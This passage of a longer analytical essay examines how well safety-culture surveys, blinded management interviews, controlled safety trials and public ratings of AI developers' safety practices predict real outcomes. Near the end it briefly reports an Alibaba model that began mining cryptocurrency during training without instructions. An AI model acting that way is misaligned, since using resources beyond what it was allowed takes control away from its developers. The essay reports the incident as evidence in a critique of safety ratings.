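In the studies of later injuries that Beus and colleagues pooled, the link between survey scores and injuries weakened over longer follow-ups, which explained 39% of the variation among the studies. Bergman and colleagues tried to find out how long a survey remains predictive by using it to predict incidents over one month, then two, and so on up to two years. They adjusted for the region, the hazards of each site's chemical process and several other differences, but not for past incidents.

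For the more serious incidents, the survey accounted for 11% of the variance in the first month, 5% over three months and 2% over four. From the seventh month on, the figure was mostly around 1%. Bergman and colleagues conclude that the survey stops predicting these incidents after three months, and they recommend repeating it at least quarterly. For minor incidents, it kept accounting for about 5% of the variance over the full two years.

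The three-month limit is doubtful. Because the sample was small, the researchers ignored statistical significance and counted anything above 1% as a real effect. But with only 42 sites and about eight other factors in the analysis, a column of random numbers would account for about 2% on average. The 11% in the first month is well above that, but a single month contains few serious incidents, so one or two sites could have made a large difference. A company would be unwise to start quarterly surveys on this evidence alone, especially if staff tire of them and answer less carefully.

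The survey did not predict near misses at all. Reporting bias may be one reason. The average near-miss rate rose from 6.0 in the month before the survey to 26.5 in the third month after it, while minor incidents hardly changed. By the seventh month the near-miss rate was back to 6.3. Rates varied so much between sites during the peak that a few sites probably produced most of it. A reporting drive at those sites seems more likely than a fourfold increase in danger that disappeared a few months later.

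### Choosing sites to inspect

Suppose a regulator with 63 plants has enough inspectors for extra inspections at 16 of them, and wants to choose the 16 that will perform worst next year. If it picks them at random, it will get about four right. If it picks those with the lowest survey scores, and the survey correlates with performance at −0.27, it will get about six right, so it will miss about ten of the worst plants and inspect ten others instead. If it picks by a past record that correlates with the next year's at 0.71, as it did for serious incidents at the chemical company, it will get about ten right.

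A survey could be more useful where the past record is uninformative, such as at a new site or for the largest accidents, which almost no site has had. These studies can't show whether surveys predict such accidents, because researchers had to count lesser events instead, such as shutdowns and impurities. If those events have the same causes as a major accident, a low survey score is a warning of one, but nobody has tested this directly.

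Cooper and Phillips, in *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship*, found that changes in survey scores didn't reliably match changes in how safely people were seen to work. Managers who raise the score with a campaign may therefore have changed mainly what staff say. Morrow and colleagues recommend surveying the same plants repeatedly and recording their performance every year to learn whether a falling score comes before worse performance. Researchers could then also compare each survey with a forecast based only on the plant's earlier results.

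## Management practices scored by interviewers who did not know the results

In the nuclear study, staff and inspectors both knew how each plant had been performing. In 2004 the economists Nick Bloom and John Van Reenen set up a survey of factory management whose interviewers did not know how the firms were doing, to keep results from influencing the ratings. *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices across Firms and Countries* (Bloom and Van Reenen, 2007) describes the first round, which covered 732 manufacturers in the United States, France, Germany and the United Kingdom. The project grew into the World Management Survey, which by 2021 had covered more than 13,000 firms and 4,000 schools and hospitals (Scur, Sadun and colleagues, 2021, *World Management Survey at 18*). The questions are about production, targets and promotion, but researchers could use the same method to study safety.

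### Blinding both sides of a phone call

The interviewers were business students. The team gave them each firm's name and contact details but no financial information. It also picked firms the students were unlikely to have heard of; the median firm had 675 employees. The students' pay depended on how many interviews they completed, so they had little reason to spend time looking up a firm first.

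The plant managers interviewed by phone did not know they were being scored. Interviewers asked open questions, such as how the firm promotes people, instead of whether it promotes them by length of service, so that managers could not easily guess which answers would score well. The interviewers then kept asking for examples until they could judge what usually happened at the plant. A university ethics committee accepted the deception because the data were confidential and the team sent managers an explanation afterwards.

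About 54% of the firms the team contacted took part, and they were no more productive than those that refused. This is reassuring, because a survey of mainly successful firms would have had much the same problem as the business bestsellers.

Interviewers scored 18 practices from 1 to 5 on a fixed scale. One of these, how a plant deals with problems, is close to what a safety researcher would want to know. The interviewer asked the manager, "How do problems typically get exposed and fixed?", then asked him or her to describe a recent problem and say whether staff ever suggested improvements. The table paraphrases the scale and gives one of the team's examples for each level.

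| Score | What the interviewer looks for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody improves the process when a problem occurs | A US firm has no formal or informal way of recording or improving its processes |
| 3 | All staff in an area meet weekly to improve its performance | A US firm collects suggestions in an anonymous box and reviews them at a weekly meeting |
| 5 | Finding problems is part of everyone's job, and fixing them is routine | Staff at a German firm film critical steps and log every problem in a database, and a manager has to sign off each one |

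Interviewers could also give a 2 or a 4. The World Management Survey's *Overview of Management Questions Across Sectors* (2010) has almost the same questions for schools and shops.

The scale came from McKinsey, whose former consultants wrote *In Search of Excellence*, so some of the scale's ideas about good management may have come from admiring successful companies. This matters less than it might seem because the survey sampled firms at random from lists of medium-sized manufacturers, leaving out McKinsey's clients, and the researchers could check whether the practices went with good results across the whole sample.

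### Agreement between scorers

In later rounds, a second person listened silently to almost three quarters of the calls and scored them independently. Bloom, Lemos and colleagues (2014) report in *The New Empirical Economics of Management* that the two sets of scores correlated at 0.887, so the scale was clear enough for two people to interpret the same answers similarly. But their agreement doesn't show that the answers were accurate, because both heard the same manager, who may have been exaggerating.

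Repeat interviews are a harder test. In 2004 a different interviewer called a different manager at 64 of the firms, usually at another plant, and the two scores correlated at 0.73. When the team later did this at 222 firms, the correlation was only 0.51. Some of the disagreement must be real, because two plants in one firm can be managed differently, and the rest is error. With a correlation of 0.51, firms that score well above average in one interview will, on average, score only about half as far above it in the next.

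An error of this size does little harm in a study of thousands of firms, but it would matter a lot in a comparison of five. More interviews at each firm would reduce the error. If single interviews correlate at 0.51, the averages of two separate sets of five interviews should correlate at about 0.84.

High agreement doesn't rule out the halo effect. Two managers at a thriving firm both know it is thriving and might both describe it too generously. Interviewers can also form a general impression during a call, even if they know nothing about the firm's finances. A single factor accounted for 48% of the variation in the 18 scores, which could mean that good practices go together or that a confident manager gets good marks for everything. Scores also depended somewhat on the circumstances of the call, and were highest for senior managers on Friday mornings and lowest for junior managers on Monday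 afternoons. The researchers adjusted for this and for differences between interviewers, which they could estimate because interviewers had made more than 50 calls each on average.

### Productivity and bankruptcy

The researchers took performance figures from company accounts rather than from managers. A firm at the 75th percentile for management was 3.2–7.5% more productive than a firm at the 25th, depending on what else the researchers adjusted for. The gap between the same percentiles for productivity was 32%, so management scores could account for roughly a tenth to a quarter of it. Of the 18 questions, the one about exposing and fixing problems had the strongest link to productivity, but the margins of error are too wide to say that it matters most.

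These accounts covered 1994 to 2004, so most predated the interviews. The productivity results therefore compare blinded scores with past performance, rather than following firms forward after they were scored. Interviewers didn't know the firms' results, which protected their scoring, but the managers knew how the past ten years had gone. The sample also left out firms that had closed before 2004.

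Bloom and Van Reenen knew that managers of successful firms might sound too optimistic. They reasoned that recent improvement should affect a manager's mood more than long-standing success does, so they tested whether firms with fast recent productivity growth got higher scores. Firms whose productivity grew 10 percentage points faster over the previous year scored only about 0.01 points higher, or 0.04 at the top of the margin of error. By comparison, the gap between firms at the upper and lower quartiles of management scores was about one point. This is fairly good evidence that a good year did not inflate the scores. It is less helpful for firms that have done well for decades, whose managers may sincerely believe that everything they do is excellent.

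Firms with low management scores were significantly more likely to go bankrupt in the year after the interviews. Only eight firms went bankrupt, so one or two different bankruptcies could have changed the result. But *Management as a Technology?* (Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen, 2016), which used further rounds of interviews up to 2014 and a sample of 11,383 firms, also found that better-managed firms were less likely to fail.

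None of this shows that the practices cause the results, because a profitable firm can afford better managers and systems. The practices could also look less effective than they are if firms overhaul their management only when they are in trouble, much as a site might start holding safety meetings after an accident. To test for causation, researchers had to introduce the practices themselves.

### Free consulting for Indian weaving firms

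Bloom and four colleagues studied cotton-weaving firms near Mumbai, most of which lacked basic procedures for controlling quality and stock. They offered 66 firms of a suitable size free help from the consulting firm Accenture. Senior managers had to spend a day a week on the project, and 17 firms agreed to take part. An early draft of *Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2010) reports that the firms that agreed had almost the same management scores as those that did not.

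The researchers then divided the firms at random. At 14 plants, belonging to 11 firms, consultants spent a month diagnosing problems and four months helping managers fix them. Six plants at the other six firms got only the diagnosis, so that the researchers could collect data from them too. The study was not blinded, because the consultants knew which plants they were helping. Random assignment addressed a different problem, that better firms may be the ones that choose better practices. The main outcomes were also countable, such as defects and rolls of cloth.

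The published version of *Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2013) reports that the practices raised productivity by 17% in the first year, and that within three years the firms that got help had opened more plants. The Innovation Growth Lab, which keeps a database of such trials, reports that output rose by 9.4%, stocks of materials fell by about a sixth and defects fell by about a third. IPA's *Impact of Management Consulting on Firm Productivity in India* puts the fall in defects at about half. The researchers estimated that profit rose by about $325,000 per plant a year, more than the help would have cost at market rates.

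The experiment included only seventeen firms, all of which had volunteered. Firms that already use these practices would presumably gain less. But the experiment supports the survey, because the estimated benefit of a given rise in the management score was similar to the estimate based on the survey's correlations.

The researchers returned in 2017, nine years after the experiment. *Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) reports that the plants that got help had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted but still used many more of them than the comparison plants did. Managers often blamed staff turnover and directors' lack of time for the dropped practices. The practices had hardly spread to other firms in the study, but many had spread to other plants in the same firms. If the researchers had used those plants as the comparison group, most of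 the difference in practices would have disappeared by 2017.

The lasting effect on performance is less certain. The Innovation Growth Lab reports that firms that got the full help had 26.7% more looms per employee than the others. In an earlier version of the follow-up paper, Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2018) call the gap in performance significant. But in a brief from the same year, they say neither the rise in looms nor the fall in workers was statistically significant on its own.

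### Blinded scoring of safety practices

A study of safety could copy most of the interview method. Researchers would write the questions and the scale before collecting any answers, ask for recent examples, keep accident records away from the scorers and have a second person score each interview. For instance, they could ask engineers to describe the last time someone stopped a job over a safety concern and score what happened next. They could also give each scorer many companies' answers to one question, instead of everything one company's staff said. Johnson and Vidulich's experiment on the order of ratings suggests that this would reduce the halo effect. At the end, scorers could guess which companies had had accidents. If they guessed much better than chance, the interviews probably contained clues to the results.

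*International data on measuring management practices* (Bloom, Lemos and colleagues, 2016) concludes that open questions get better answers than tick-box surveys but cost more. Scur and colleagues put the price at $300–500 per interview and call it the main obstacle to a larger sample. The cost would hardly matter for AI developers, because there are so few of them. Twenty interviews at each of ten companies would cost at most $100,000 at those rates, although the interviewers would need to know more about AI than business students do.

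The survey's scale for good management would not suit safety. It gives high marks for demanding targets and rewarding people who meet them, and one manager in the 2004 survey set aggressive goals even for the security staff. In their 2014 review, Bloom and colleagues discuss the objection that managers who are rewarded for output may neglect safety maintenance, which is harder to observe. They reply that high-scoring firms perform better. This is a good answer for productivity, but a plant that skips maintenance may look more productive for years. BP and Transocean also rewarded what they could easily measure.

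Higher scores on a management scale that works in factories can accompany worse results elsewhere. The review describes a study by Imran Rasul and Daniel Rogger of 4,721 Nigerian civil service projects, such as dams and roads. Organizations with higher management scores were less likely to complete their projects. Rasul and Rogger suspect that close monitoring discouraged officials who already wanted to do a good job. Researchers might find something similar at an AI developer, where much of the work is also hard to specify in advance.

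Hospitals offer the most relevant results for safety. Among 100 British hospitals, those with management scores one standard deviation higher had, on average, a death rate after emergency heart attacks about one percentage point lower, for example 16% instead of 17%. Other researchers found a similar pattern in the United States. These are correlations, and hospitals with good managers may also attract good doctors. But researchers can count deaths without relying on managers' opinions, and there were enough deaths to compare hospitals.

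Disasters are far too rare to test safety scores this way. Accounts record every firm's productivity each year, so 732 firms provide 732 results. If each firm had a 1% annual chance of a disaster, about seven would have one each year. Even if the scores had nothing to do with safety, at least five of those seven would be in the lower-scoring half of firms 23% of the time. Ten companies with the same risk would have about one disaster in a decade. Blinding makes the scores fairer, but researchers would still need a surrogate outcome to compare them with.

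Blinding also worked in 2004 partly because the firms were little known. Someone who interviews an engineer at OpenAI or Anthropic has almost certainly read about the company's products, disputes and accidents, and removing names from a transcript may not hide which company it came from. The company would probably also have to know that the interviews were about safety before it agreed to them. Its managers would then have more reason than a weaving firm's to describe the official policy instead of what people actually do.

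## Safety programmes tested against comparison groups

Bloom and colleagues could tell how much the consultants in India helped because they also measured plants that got only a diagnosis. Most studies of safety programs, like the Genesis hospitals' report of zero events, have no such comparison. In *Evaluating Interventions to Make Healthcare Safer*, Benning (2011) reviewed 245 publications on complex programs to protect patients. Benning's figures imply that about 72% of the studies had no comparison group over the same period.

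Studies with a comparison group have found more modest effects. A British programme to make whole hospitals safer added little to improvements that were happening anyway. But random inspections of Californian workplaces reduced injuries, and feedback to supervisors at one factory improved the results of safety audits.

### The Safer Patients Initiative

The Health Foundation, a British charity, set up the Safer Patients Initiative to make whole hospitals safer. In the first phase, from January 2005 to September 2006, it spent £775,000 on each of four hospitals, one in each country of the United Kingdom. An American organization, the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, trained 15–20 staff from each hospital to lead the changes. The programme covered specific practices, such as recording patients' vital signs, and also tried to build a culture of safety, partly by having senior managers visit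 the wards and ask about concerns. One aim was to halve adverse events, which are injuries caused by care rather than by the illness.

*Large scale organisational intervention to improve patient safety in four UK hospitals* (Benning, Ghaleb and colleagues, 2011) compared four hospitals in a safety programme with 18 others in England. *Multiple component patient safety intervention in English hospitals* (Benning, Dixon-Woods and colleagues, 2011) evaluated a second phase by comparing nine programme hospitals with nine matched ones. Both studies subtracted the change in the comparison hospitals from the change in the programme hospitals, a method called difference in differences. The comparison is fair only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the programme. This might not be true, because the hospitals were not assigned at random.

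The evaluators looked for changes in culture using the 11 scores they judged relevant out of 28 in a national staff survey. In the first phase, only the score for organizational climate improved significantly more at the program hospitals, by 0.08 points on a five-point scale. In the second phase, the same score moved by a similar amount, 0.07 points, in favor of the comparison hospitals.

Senior managers were enthusiastic about the programme, and nearly all of the 60 interviewed could describe it accurately. But a researcher who spent about 300 hours observing medical wards found that most ward staff knew little about it. Some thought it had created an elite group with better career prospects. One staff member recalled that a senior manager had visited the ward, asked about concerns and sent a letter of thanks, and that nobody had heard anything since. Interviews with managers alone would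 have made the programme look much more successful.

### Patient records with the dates removed

The evaluators also wanted evidence that did not depend on what staff chose to say or report, so they collected the medical notes of patients over 65 with serious breathing problems such as pneumonia. These patients can deteriorate quickly, and all four hospitals in the first phase were supposed to be getting better at noticing it. The evaluators removed the year of admission and anything that identified the patient or hospital. Two independent pharmacists then checked 1,237 sets of notes against written criteria, whereas at Genesis the hospitals' own staff did the checking.

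Benning and colleagues also tested how well the blinding worked. The pharmacists could identify the hospital in 1% of cases and the period in 14%. They got better at spotting prescribing errors with experience and then got worse, apparently because they were tired. If they had read all the older notes first, this drift could have looked like a change in care, but they read the notes in a scrambled order.

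Reviewers agreed far more when they applied specific criteria than when they made general judgments. The pharmacists' agreement on prescribing errors was about 0.7, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. When two doctors read 91 sets of notes for errors of any kind, their agreement was only 0.15, so low that a real improvement could easily go undetected.

### Improvement in both groups

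The table shows some of the results. The infection figures, which are medians across hospitals, come from Benning's thesis.

| Measure | Phase | Program hospitals, before and after | Comparison hospitals, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff recorded breathing rate 6–12 hours after admission | 1 | 37%, 78% | 40%, 69% |
| Staff used a severity score for pneumonia | 1 | 2%, 9% | 2%, 23% |
| Staff used a severity score for pneumonia | 2 | 2%, 42% | 2%, 21% |
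| *C. difficile* infections per 1,000 bed days | 2 | 1.37, 0.66 | 1.26, 0.77 |
| MRSA infections per 100,000 bed days | 2 | 17.8, 6.8 | 17.4, 4.3 |
| Deaths among the patients in the review | 1 | 17%, 13% | 11%, 16% |
| Deaths among the patients in the review | 2 | 10%, 6% | 17%, 21% |

The program's clearest success was in the recording of breathing rates. Recording rose by 41 percentage points at the program hospitals and by 29 points at the others, a statistically significant difference of 12 points. In a before-and-after study, all 41 points would have looked like the program's effect, although hospitals without the program improved by about 70% as much.

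Without a comparison group, the infection results would have been even more misleading. The program included training in hand hygiene, and MRSA, a bacterium that resists common antibiotics, fell by 62% at the program hospitals. But it fell by 75% at the comparison hospitals. *C. difficile*, which causes severe diarrhea, fell somewhat more at the program hospitals. Neither difference was significant.

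A likely reason for the general trend is a national campaign that began in 2004 and put alcohol hand rub beside hospital beds. According to the *National observational study to evaluate the Cleanyourhands campaign*, hospitals' purchases of soap and hand rub rose from 22 to 60 ml per patient per day, while MRSA bloodstream infections roughly halved. Hospitals that bought more hand rub tended to have fewer of these infections, even after the researchers adjusted for other government measures. However, the campaign covered the whole country, so there were no hospitals without it to compare against. Bloodstream infections with a closely related bacterium that doesn't resist the same antibiotics did not fall, which is puzzling if cleaner hands were the main cause.

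Deaths are harder to interpret. In both phases, the death rate fell at the program hospitals and rose at the comparison hospitals. Benning and colleagues tested so many measures that they required a result to have less than a 1% probability of arising by chance. Neither difference met that standard, though the one in the second phase would have met the usual 5% standard. They argue that fewer than 8% of the deaths were avoidable, so better care could not explain such a large gap. This assumes that reviewers could recognize an avoidable death from the notes, and doctors in the first phase had agreed poorly on similar questions. Still, Benning and colleagues are probably right, because the death rate before the second phase began was 17% at the comparison hospitals and 10% at the program hospitals, which suggests that they were treating different kinds of patients.

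### Random inspections in California

Safety inspections are difficult to evaluate because inspectors tend to go where accidents have happened. Suppose 100 equally dangerous workplaces average two injuries a year each. By chance, about 14 will have four or more injuries in any given year, and those 14 will average about 4.5. If inspectors visit those 14, injuries there will probably fall by more than half the following year, even if the inspections have no effect. A researcher who compares inspected and uninspected workplaces over the first year may make the opposite mistake and conclude that inspections are harmful, because the inspected workplaces had more injuries.

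California's workplace safety regulator chose some of its inspections at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Random selection did not depend on the previous year's accidents or the quality of management, so only chance could make the chosen workplaces different from the other eligible ones before the inspections. Matching each workplace with a similar one made the comparison more precise.

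Harvard's summary of the study (2012) describes the inspected businesses as single-plant firms. This also helps the comparison, because an inspected firm had no sister plant in the other group that could copy its new practices, as sister plants did in India.

Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries than the comparison firms and 26% lower costs for compensating injured workers. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment, wages or sales, or put firms out of business. Costs fell by a larger percentage than injuries, which could mean that inspections were especially good at preventing serious injuries. But a few very expensive injuries can greatly change total costs, so the 26% figure is probably less certain than the 9% figure.

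Reporting bias could still have affected the count. A firm that has just been inspected may report injuries more fully, which would hide some of the benefit, or become more reluctant to report them. The study also can't show whether inspections changed anyone's beliefs or habits, or whether firms only fixed the hazards that inspectors pointed out. A regulator might be happy with either, but fixing one hazard is unlikely to help with the next.

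### Feedback to supervisors

Researchers have run a few trials aimed directly at safety climate. *Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication as Leverage for Safety Climate* (Zohar and Polachek, 2014) reports that a search of peer-reviewed journals found no earlier trials. *Improving safety climate and behavior through a multifaceted intervention* (Bronkhorst, Tummers and Steijn, 2018) lists several older trials, including two from papers that Zohar wrote or co-wrote.

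Zohar and Polachek's trial took place at a company that builds sections of large metal structures. The researchers randomly picked the supervisors of 13 of its 26 teams to receive feedback. One was about to retire and refused, so they replaced that team with another chosen at random. Students phoned workers at random times during the day and asked how important safety, speed and teamwork had seemed to be to their supervisor when they last spoke. Each of the 13 supervisors saw their team's average answers twice, six weeks apart, and set targets for the next round. The students also phoned workers in the other 13 teams, but those supervisors got no feedback until the study was over.

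Two outside consultants, who didn't know which teams were getting feedback, inspected every team's work area before and after. On a ten-point scale, the average score rose from 6.0 to 7.8 in the teams with feedback and fell from 6.2 to 6.1 in the teams without it. Safety climate, on a five-point scale, rose by 0.61 points with feedback and 0.10 without. The difference between these changes is about 0.7 standard deviations, which is large for two conversations of 30–45 minutes.

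The audits are better evidence than the climate scores because the auditors were blinded and had no reason to favor either group. The climate questionnaire asked whether the supervisor put safety first, and the feedback had encouraged supervisors to sound as if they did. Workers' reports of their own safe behavior rose by 0.39 points with feedback and by 0.18 without, so a before-and-after study with no comparison group would have made the benefit look almost twice as large. Zohar and Polachek suggest that hearing about the project and answering the phone calls may have influenced the comparison teams too.

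The trial has other weaknesses. The researchers measured the results only 6–8 weeks after the feedback phase ended, and they did not count injuries. They also give an average rating of 0.77 for messages about teamwork, on a scale reported to start at 1, so they must have either rescaled the answers or made a mistake. But the trial needed many teams rather than many companies, so a single AI developer could run a similar one.

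Bronkhorst and colleagues tested a broader programme with 520 healthcare staff in five organisations. The programme and comparison groups had similar scores for climate and behaviour beforehand, and the programme group scored significantly higher afterwards. The scores again came from staff, so we can't tell from them whether patients or workers suffered fewer injuries.

Reviews have found little stronger evidence. *Do large-scale hospital- and system-wide interventions improve patient outcomes* covers six studies of hospital-wide programs, two of which are the evaluations of the Safer Patients Initiative. In *Review of the Literature Pertinent to the Evaluation of Safety Culture Interventions*, Branch and Olson (2011) advised the US nuclear regulator that there was no simple way to improve safety culture or to predict whether an attempt would work.

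*Use of the Hospital Survey of Patient Safety Culture in Norwegian Hospitals* describes six Norwegian studies of attempts to improve safety. The largest improvement was at Haukeland University Hospital, where staff ratings of managers' support for safety rose from 2.83 to 3.15 between 2009 and 2017. The hospital had introduced a surgical checklist in different units at different times, in random order, along with a broader safety programme. This design can show the checklist's effect by comparing units that have it with units still waiting for it. It can't show whether the programme or a general trend caused the rise over eight years, because by the end there are normally no waiting units left to compare.

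### What a disappointing average can hide

Broad programs are rarely carried out evenly, so a poor average result might only mean that many wards barely took part. Benning and colleagues acknowledge that the staff who led the program may have concentrated on places such as intensive care, where the tasks were easier to define. They also did not choose the wards they observed for being active in the program.

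The second phase also measured deaths in intensive care. The ratio of actual to expected deaths fell from 1.04 to 0.97 at the program hospitals and rose from 1.14 to 1.24 at the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. A hospital considering buying the program needs to know what happens when ordinary, busy staff try to carry it out, so the average result is the right one to use, even if a few keen wards do much better.

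Another possibility is that the comparison hospitals were doing much the same things. Half of those in the first phase were due to join the second, and the government was promoting similar practices everywhere. Benning and colleagues agree that this may have made the program's effect harder to detect. They measured what the program added to whatever else hospitals were doing, so their results can't show that the practices themselves are useless. The Health Foundation's *Pursuing the continuous improvement of patient safety* (2015) calls the improvement across all hospitals "cause for celebration, not commiseration". The improvement was good for patients, but a funder could still reasonably ask what the program had added for £775,000 per hospital.

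The Health Foundation's *Safer Patients Initiative* (2011) also reports significant improvements in particular wards and units. Some of these may well be real, because the evaluation was too small to rule out large benefits for rare events. In the first phase, adverse events fell from 6.2 to 3.7 per 100 patients at the programme hospitals and rose from 2.9 to 4.8 at the others. Relative to the general trend, the programme's effect could be anything from a 91% reduction to an 84% increase, which easily includes its target of a 50% cut. Prescribing errors were much more common, so the evidence on them is firm enough to put a reduction of more than about 10% outside the margin of error.

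But picking out the successful wards afterwards selects on outcomes again. If 40 wards try a useless programme and each has an even chance of improving anyway, about 20 will improve, and somebody will find something they have in common.

Judging a program by the wards that followed it most closely has a similar problem. *Can patient involvement improve patient safety?* describes a trial that randomly assigned 33 British hospital wards either to collect patients' views on safety and act on them or to carry on as usual. The program had no significant effect after six or 12 months, but the wards that followed it most closely improved the most. The program may work when staff carry it out properly, or those wards may have had enough nurses and a capable manager, which would make them more likely both to follow any program closely and to improve without one. To find out which explanation is right,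 researchers could give a randomly chosen half of the program wards extra help with carrying it out.

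## Public ratings of AI developers' safety practices

People who rate AI developers nearly always know which company they are rating, whereas the pharmacists who checked patients' notes for the Safer Patients Initiative rarely knew which hospital the notes came from. The raters also work mostly from what the companies choose to publish. The best-known rating, the AI Safety Index, combines a company's policies, test results and recent incidents in one grade. A narrower study scored only the text of companies' safety policies, which makes its scores easier to check but less informative about what staff do.

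### How the AI Safety Index makes a grade

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the fourth edition of its *AI Safety Index* in July 2026. The index grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The institute's staff collected company documents, research papers, test results and news reports up to June 3, and sent each company a survey. They sorted the evidence into grading sheets by indicator and company. Seven outside experts gave letter grades in the domains they knew best and chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

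On a scale where a B is worth 3.0 and an F is worth 0, Anthropic scored highest with 2.66, a C+. OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01) each got a C, Meta got a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral each got an F.

Some of these scores were just below a grade boundary. OpenAI missed a C+, its grade in the previous edition, by 0.02 points. If five reviewers graded each domain, OpenAI would have kept its C+ if two of them had each raised one mark from C to C+. xAI scored 0.65 and needed 0.7 for a D-.

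The indicators also differ in kind. Some are counts, such as papers on technical safety research since 2023 (46 from Anthropic, 40 from Google DeepMind, none from xAI). Others are models' scores on standard tests. One is whether the company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, which is more a matter of opinion than of safety practice. Another is whether the company answered the Future of Life Institute's own survey. The institute acknowledges that it may undervalue safety culture by focusing on what it can document.

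### Scoring a sentence about risk culture

Stelling, Murray and colleagues took a more uniform approach in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They work or have worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that specializes in risk management. They scored 12 safety frameworks, which are companies' published policies for handling catastrophic risks from their models, and ignored everything else the companies had published. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave each framework one of seven scores from 0 to 100% on each criterion, depending on how fully it covered the point. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and the median was 18%.

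Three of the criteria concern risk culture: what leaders say about risk, what staff do day to day, and whether people can speak up. The table gives some of the scores and the passages they are based on.

| Criterion | Company | Score | What the framework contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership | xAI | 50% | A statement that xAI "seriously considers safety and security", and warnings about AI risks |
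| Leadership | Google DeepMind | 10% | A statement that the framework complements Google's other responsibility practices |
| Daily practice | NVIDIA | 75% | Risk-aware habits in daily work, interviews with engineers, regular safety drills |
| Daily practice | Anthropic | 50% | Compulsory training in information security |
| Daily practice | xAI | 50% | A possible survey of employees about future developments in AI |
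| Speaking up | Anthropic | 90% | Anonymous reports, protection from retaliation, no contracts that deter staff from raising safety concerns publicly |
| Speaking up | xAI | 75% | Protection for whistleblowers, including those who go to the government |
| Speaking up | OpenAI | 25% | A whistleblower policy, but no promise not to retaliate |

These scores measure how much a company has written down and how firmly it is worded. NVIDIA would get the same 75% whether it held safety drills every month or had never held one. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company with strong habits but sparse documents will score too low, and one that writes well but doesn't follow through will score too high. They also didn't assess whether a promised process was any good, so a company can get credit for promising an outside audit and then hire an auditor who knows little about AI.

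Even scoring the text takes judgment. Under the study's rules, "we may" scores lower than "we will", yet a survey that xAI may run scored the same as Anthropic's compulsory training. This is defensible, because a survey about future AI is closer to the subject than a course on passwords, but another reader might well have scored them differently.

The choice of documents matters more. In the framework study, xAI scored three times as high as OpenAI on speaking up. But when Future of Life Institute staff rated the same companies' whistleblowing policies on 29 items, OpenAI averaged 5.4 out of 10 and xAI averaged 1.0. The results probably differ because OpenAI keeps its rules on raising concerns in a separate public document, which the framework study didn't count. xAI has no such public policy, only a statement that employees have protections.

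Neither score shows what happens to an engineer who reports a problem. The Index's reviewers tried to take this into account. Meta's policy averaged a respectable 4.7, but reviewers marked the company down because it had enforced a non-disparagement agreement and suppressed dissent in other cases. They also found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba did not match their policies. This is better than judging companies by their policies alone, but it depends on cases that became public. Some reviewers noted that DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral had no reported cases of retaliation, but a company may have none because it lacks a good way to report problems.

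A company could also raise its framework score without changing its practices. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a framework matching the best existing one on every criterion would score 54%, 20 points ahead of Anthropic. Companies outside the leading group already have the top score on 16 of the 65 criteria. Stelling and colleagues suggest that some of them may find it easier to make ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, came third overall with a framework that SaferAI had helped to write, as the paper discloses.

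### Reviewers who know the companies

The Index's reviewers could not have been blinded to which company they were grading. The grading sheets name each company, and the panelists, such as the computer scientist Stuart Russell, work on AI safety and policy. Most of them had also graded the previous edition. Each received the evidence for all six domains, so someone grading whistleblowing policies could have read about lawsuits over suicides a few pages earlier.

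If a general impression of each company influenced the grades, grades in different domains should be strongly correlated, and they are. With the letters converted to numbers, grades in five of the six domains correlate with one another at 0.85 to 0.97 across the nine companies. Thorndike was suspicious of lower correlations, 0.5 to 0.6, in one officer's ratings. The sixth domain, Current Harms, correlates with the others at 0.60 to 0.79. It includes models' results on standard tests, which don't depend on anyone's opinion of the company.

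These correlations could have causes other than a halo effect. A company that can afford a large safety staff will probably both run more tests and write better policies. One that publishes very little will get poor marks in every domain because reviewers have little to grade. Averaging several reviewers' marks also removes some random error, which makes correlations higher than they would be for a single rater like Thorndike's officer. But readers can't use the Index to find out which practices matter, because companies that score well on one domain mostly score well on the others too.

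### Incidents inside the grade

In 2026 the Future of Life Institute added an indicator to its ratings that covers major safety incidents and how each company responded. It describes the indicator as a "reality check" on companies' stated safety measures. Incidents also count under whistleblowing. Reviewers gave xAI an F in the Current Harms domain and wrote that its image generator had produced sexualized images of minors.

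Someone choosing a chatbot for a school would want to know about a company's past incidents, so a rating should reflect them. But this makes the grade misleading as a measure of safety practices. Suppose two companies have identical practices and a C in every domain. One has a serious incident, and reviewers lower its mark for Current Harms to an F. Its overall score falls from 2.0 to 1.67, a D+. If a researcher later finds that companies with lower grades have had more incidents, that is partly because reviewers lowered the grades in response to those incidents.

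Incidents are also hard to compare across companies. OpenAI has far more users than Mistral, so there are more opportunities for something to go wrong, and the Index doesn't adjust for this. Companies differ in what they disclose, too. An Alibaba model began mining cryptocurrency without instructions during training, and the public knows about it because Alibaba's researchers described it in a paper. Reviewers gave the company credit for its response, but a company that kept a similar event secret would not have had to explain it.

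Sometimes the facts are still in dispute. The evidence on Anthropic included press reports that the US military may have used its model in a strike on a school in Iran. Anthropic had neither confirmed nor denied this, and an official investigation was continuing. Reviewers criticized Anthropic's "questionable military engagements". The deaths of many children could easily affect how a reviewer judges the company's other decisions, much as a patient's permanent injury affected the anesthesiologists' judgments in the study by Caplan and colleagues.

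### Agreement among raters

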